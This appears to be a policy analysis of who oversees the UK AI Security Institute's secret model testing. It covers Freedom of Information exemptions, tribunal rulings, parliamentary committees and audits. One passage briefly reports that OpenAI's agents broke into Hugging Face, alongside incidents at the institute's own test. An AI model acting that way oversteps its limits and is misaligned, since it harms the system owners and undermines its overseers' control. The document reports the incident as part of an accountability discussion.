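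The reorganisation of July 2026 moved AISI into the Cabinet Office, one of the four departments responsible for thresholds. This may bring worrying results more quickly to someone with the authority to judge them, but the Cabinet Office did not mention thresholds when it announced the move, and the other three departments presumably keep their share of the responsibility. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, found AI policy so fragmented after the reorganisation that it was unclear how much of it the AI minister would oversee day to day.

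### How the Freedom of Information Act treats each body

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone ask a public authority whether it holds particular information and, if so, request a copy. The authority must comply unless an exemption applies. Some exemptions are absolute, while qualified ones also require the authority to weigh the public interest in disclosure against the public interest in secrecy.

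GCHQ is outside the Act because the definition of a government department excludes it. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, so it is outside the Act too. A requester could ask AISI's department for its correspondence with the NCSC, but section 23 exempts any information that GCHQ supplied, directly or indirectly, or that relates to GCHQ. The exemption is absolute. The department could withhold even a harmless email from an NCSC specialist to AISI about the layout of a practice network, without showing that its release would cause harm.

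The Act does apply to Dstl, as part of the Ministry of Defence, and section 23 does not list Dstl among the security bodies it protects. To withhold information about Dstl's work for AISI, officials would normally have to use section 24, which applies where secrecy is required to safeguard national security, or section 26, which covers harm to defence. Both exemptions are qualified, so a requester can argue that the public interest favours disclosure, which is not possible for the NCSC.

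AISI was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so that department answered requests about it. That duty should have passed to the Cabinet Office when AISI moved there in July 2026.

Two further exemptions protect developers. Section 43, a qualified exemption, covers trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests. Section 41 covers information an authority received in confidence, if the person who provided it could sue for breach of confidence over its disclosure. This exemption is formally absolute, although courts consider the public interest when deciding whether there is a breach. Section 41 would fit a developer's private account of its safeguards well. It fits a test score less well because AISI produced the score, so officials would more likely argue that publishing it would damage the company or national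 security.

| Body | Does the Act apply? | Exemptions most likely to matter |
|---|---|---|
| GCHQ | No | Section 23 protects its information in other bodies' files |
| NCSC | No, as part of GCHQ | Section 23, in the same way |
| Dstl | Yes, through the Ministry of Defence | Sections 24 and 26, both qualified |
| AISI | Yes, through its department | Section 23 for anything from or about GCHQ; sections 24, 41 and 43 for the rest |

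An authority can also refuse to confirm or deny holding the information. It may cite sections 23 and 24 as alternatives without indicating which one applies, so that the refusal does not reveal whether GCHQ was involved. But an exemption allows an authority to withhold information and does not require it to, so ministers can still choose to publish. AISI, for example, publicly credited the NCSC with a consulting role on its harder cyber ranges.

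### Requests and rulings

At least one person has used the Act to ask about AISI, requesting the guest list and budget of a conference that the institute was organising in San Francisco. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology replied within a week and disclosed part of the information (*FOI2024-00412*, 2024). No request about AISI's evaluations, or ruling on one by the Information Commissioner, appears to be public. Departments do not publish every reply, so somebody may have asked and been refused.

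The Commissioner's rulings on other subjects suggest how such a request would fare. *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (Information Commissioner's Office, 2026) is the nearest comparison. It concerned a request for the evaluation of AI tools that the Home Office had piloted for processing asylum applications. The Commissioner let the Home Office withhold the information because it concerned policymaking and some of it had been provided in confidence. A test of knowledge about nerve agents is more sensitive, so officials should have little trouble withholding it.

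AISI's former department has successfully defended refusals to release information on grounds of national security and commercial interests. The ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2025) concerns a request about the 2024 general election. The department released some of the withheld information during the Commissioner's investigation, and the Commissioner let it withhold the rest under section 24, the national security exemption, according to the summary in the ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025). A month later, the ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025) rejected a complaint about papers on ministers' meetings with Amazon, where the department had cited commercial interests among other reasons. Neither case concerned AISI, but the election case shows that a complaint can bring out more information even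 when it fails.

The First-tier Tribunal was less deferential in *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025). HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, had confirmed that it held information about its use of generative AI, then changed its reply to "neither confirm nor deny". The Commissioner accepted this, but the judges overturned the decision and ordered HMRC to state whether it held the information. SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* reports that they compared the change of reply to forcing a genie back into its bottle and gave "considerable force" to the argument that the government should account for its use of AI.

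This reasoning would help someone asking about Dstl. Peter Kyle told the chair of a Commons committee in writing that AISI and Dstl assess models together, so officials could hardly refuse to say whether they hold anything on the subject. They could still withhold the documents. The tribunal's decision does not bind later tribunals, and the tax authority had relied on an exemption for law enforcement, not on national security.

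The process can also be slow. *Edward Williams v Information Commissioner & Anor*, published by the National Archives, concerns a set of Home Office reports. The department would not disclose even their titles. Williams asked for an internal review in July 2024 and waited until the end of January 2025 for the result. He then complained to the Commissioner and appealed to the tribunal. A developer may release several models in six months, so disputed test results may no longer apply to any model people use.

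### What select committees have found out

House of Commons select committees can call witnesses and request papers, and MPs have used them to ask about AISI since its first year. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 the science committee found the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused. AISI had reason not to name them itself while it depended on their goodwill.

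On 4 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to Narayan (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what companies must report after such an incident, whether developers tested their models well enough before release, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

Three days later, Narayan (2026) was unusually frank about that summer's incidents, including AISI's own, in *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to Parliament. He wrote that established security measures of the kind the NCSC advises, together with comprehensive monitoring, "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". If he was right, the standard advice of AISI's partner, the NCSC, covered the problem, but AISI had not fully applied it in that test. He also announced £115 million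 from the Defence Investment Plan for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build a government capability for responding to incidents with AI agents. Defence funding for AI biosecurity makes a role for Dstl plausible, but Narayan did not name the organisations that would run the programmes.

The business committee then took the lead. Its *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists questions it might ask, including whether companies should decide for themselves if a model needs independent testing. On 13 October the committee heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then the four companies, then AISI and senior officials. The companies faced questions about how they work with AISI, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The hearing opened a long-term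 inquiry, so MPs can return to the subject.

These committees mostly asked about access, incidents and the law. Their published findings discussed here don't explain what Dstl, GCHQ or the NCSC contributes to a test. MPs may have had more pressing concerns that autumn. They would also have struggled to get an answer, because civil servants give evidence on behalf of ministers and can decline to discuss national security in public.

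The committees' formal remits do not match how the testing is organised. The business committee examines the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, but AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office, which the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee normally covers. The business committee questioned AISI anyway. The Defence Committee examines the Ministry of Defence and its associated bodies, so it could ask Dstl how many scientists work on AI evaluations and what that costs the defence budget, but it is not publicly known to have done so.

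### The Intelligence and Security Committee

The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) differs from a select committee. Its nine members come from both Houses, and the Prime Minister nominates them after consulting the Leader of the Opposition. They routinely see highly classified material and are subject to the Official Secrets Act. The ISC lists GCHQ, which includes the NCSC, among the organisations it oversees, but not Dstl or AISI.

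The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) does oversee some of the officials who may judge AISI's results. Its *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) describes oversight of Defence Intelligence in the Ministry of Defence, the National Security Secretariat and the Joint Intelligence Organisation in the Cabinet Office, and the Homeland Security Group in the Home Office. Three of the four departments responsible for weapons thresholds therefore contain a unit that the ISC oversees. If those units help set the thresholds, the committee could ask to see the thresholds, but it would have no matching right to question AISI, which runs the tests.

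The ISC has complained for years about gaps of this kind. During debate on the Justice and Security Bill in 2012, the government promised that the committee would oversee "substantively all" of central government's intelligence and security activities. Ministers have since given more of that work to units in ordinary policy departments, and the ISC reported that nobody had updated its memorandum of understanding with the Prime Minister to cover them. AISI, set up in a science department to study weapons and cyber-attacks, looks much like one of these units, although research on AI models is not obviously an "intelligence and security activity".

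In the two years to March 2025, the ISC held 35 full meetings to cover all the work of seven organisations. It reported that problems with its staffing, governance and remit had at times left it unable to perform its statutory functions. It may have had little time to examine GCHQ's help with AI tests, even where this fell within its remit.

Outsiders can't find out whether the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) has looked into this testing. In its *Statements*, the committee declines to comment on its work programme beyond what it publishes, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts information relating to the ISC, as it does for GCHQ.

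### Audits and reviews

The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits central government for Parliament, also has regular access to protected information within its own field, as the ISC acknowledged. Its audits of departments' accounts cover spending on AISI, but they do not check whether a marking guide is right. The NAO could also study whether AISI's testing is good value, including whether anyone with the right clearance reviews the secret parts. No such study appears to be public.

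The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, AISI's former department, paid for an outside review of the institute's methods. Its contract notice, *Justification* (2025), describes the work as a "Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies". Such a review could be valuable, but the department that commissions it also chooses the reviewer and the questions, and does not have to publish the findings. The findings of this one do not appear to be public.

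### The argument over accountability

The AI Now Institute objected to the partnership with Dstl in its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025). In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights lists lack of transparency among the problems with existing protections. Its members want a new oversight body "with teeth", as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The business committee complained that nobody independent verifies safety claims.

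Together, these complaints amount to a case against testing private products in secret. Millions of people use the models but cannot learn what the state found or what standard it applied. A company cannot tell whether AISI treated its rival more gently. AISI relies on developers' goodwill, so it has a reason to avoid upsetting them, and secrecy would hide any favours it did them and any mistakes in its tests.

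This case would be stronger if AISI were a regulator. AISI can't use a secret finding to ban a product or fine its maker, and the companies agree to the tests. But a secret finding can still affect people who never agreed to them. For example, AISI might privately warn a developer about one area of chemistry, and the developer might respond by blocking a whole class of questions. A pesticide researcher who lost a useful tool as a result wouldn't know why, and couldn't argue that the warning was mistaken.

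Defenders of secrecy can reply that the public does not need to see everything as long as somebody trustworthy does. Britain already oversees its intelligence agencies this way. Lord Beamish, who chairs the Intelligence and Security Committee, called it the only body that can scrutinise the intelligence community on the public's behalf (*Press Notice*, 2025). The committee also publishes part of what it learns. The agencies may ask it to remove passages but must show what harm publication would do, and asterisks mark each cut. If the committee rejects a request and the organisation still expects serious damage, its head must argue the case to the committee in person. The Prime Minister makes a final check before publication.

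Some scrutiny is entirely closed. In *Intelligence and Security Committee*, Starmer (2026) told Parliament that he had received the committee's closed report on cloud technologies in January and that the government had sent a closed response in March. The public learned the subject and the dates. A similar notice about AI testing would at least tell people that someone outside the government had examined it, without revealing any test questions.

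The reply works reasonably well for GCHQ and the NCSC. It fails for AISI and Dstl, which the ISC does not list among the bodies it oversees, and for the developers, because no British body oversees how they use AISI's findings. It also depends on overseers being able to judge what they are shown. Members of the ISC could ask whether a weapons scientist had checked a marking guide, but they would need specialist help to tell whether the scientist was right.

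Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could help set requirements for private firms that evaluate models for critical infrastructure, and that the UK Accreditation Service could certify the firms that meet them. They see this mainly as a way to build an industry, but published requirements would also let outsiders judge a tester's competence without seeing its results. Nothing obvious prevents the government from holding its own testers to similar requirements.

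### Whether anyone sees the whole arrangement

No single overseer appears to see all of it.

| Overseer | What it can examine | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| ISC | GCHQ, the NCSC and security units in three of the departments responsible for thresholds, including secret material | AISI and Dstl |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | AISI and developers, by questioning them | Most secret material; the agencies |
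| Defence Committee | Dstl, as part of the Ministry of Defence | Most secret material; AISI and GCHQ |
| NAO | Public spending, with access to protected information | Whether ministers have chosen the right thresholds |
| Information Commissioner | Refusals by the Ministry of Defence and AISI's department | GCHQ and the NCSC; anything nobody has requested |

The National Audit Office (NAO) comes closest, because all four bodies are publicly funded and NAO auditors can see protected material. But the law bars it from questioning the merits of a policy, so it could not challenge a minister's decision about how much risk to accept.

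Extending the ISC's remit to AISI, and to Dstl's work on AI, would close more of the gap. This would not need a new law, since the committee and the Prime Minister can agree to change their memorandum. The ISC's current list of organisations already includes the National Cyber Force, which was not among the seven in its last annual report. Committees could also work together without changing their remits. In October 2025 the chairs of five parliamentary committees, including the ISC, jointly questioned the Director of Public Prosecutions about the collapse of an official secrets case. A joint session on AI testing could bring together the members who oversee GCHQ, Dstl and AISI, but only those from the ISC would routinely have access to the secret parts of the testing.
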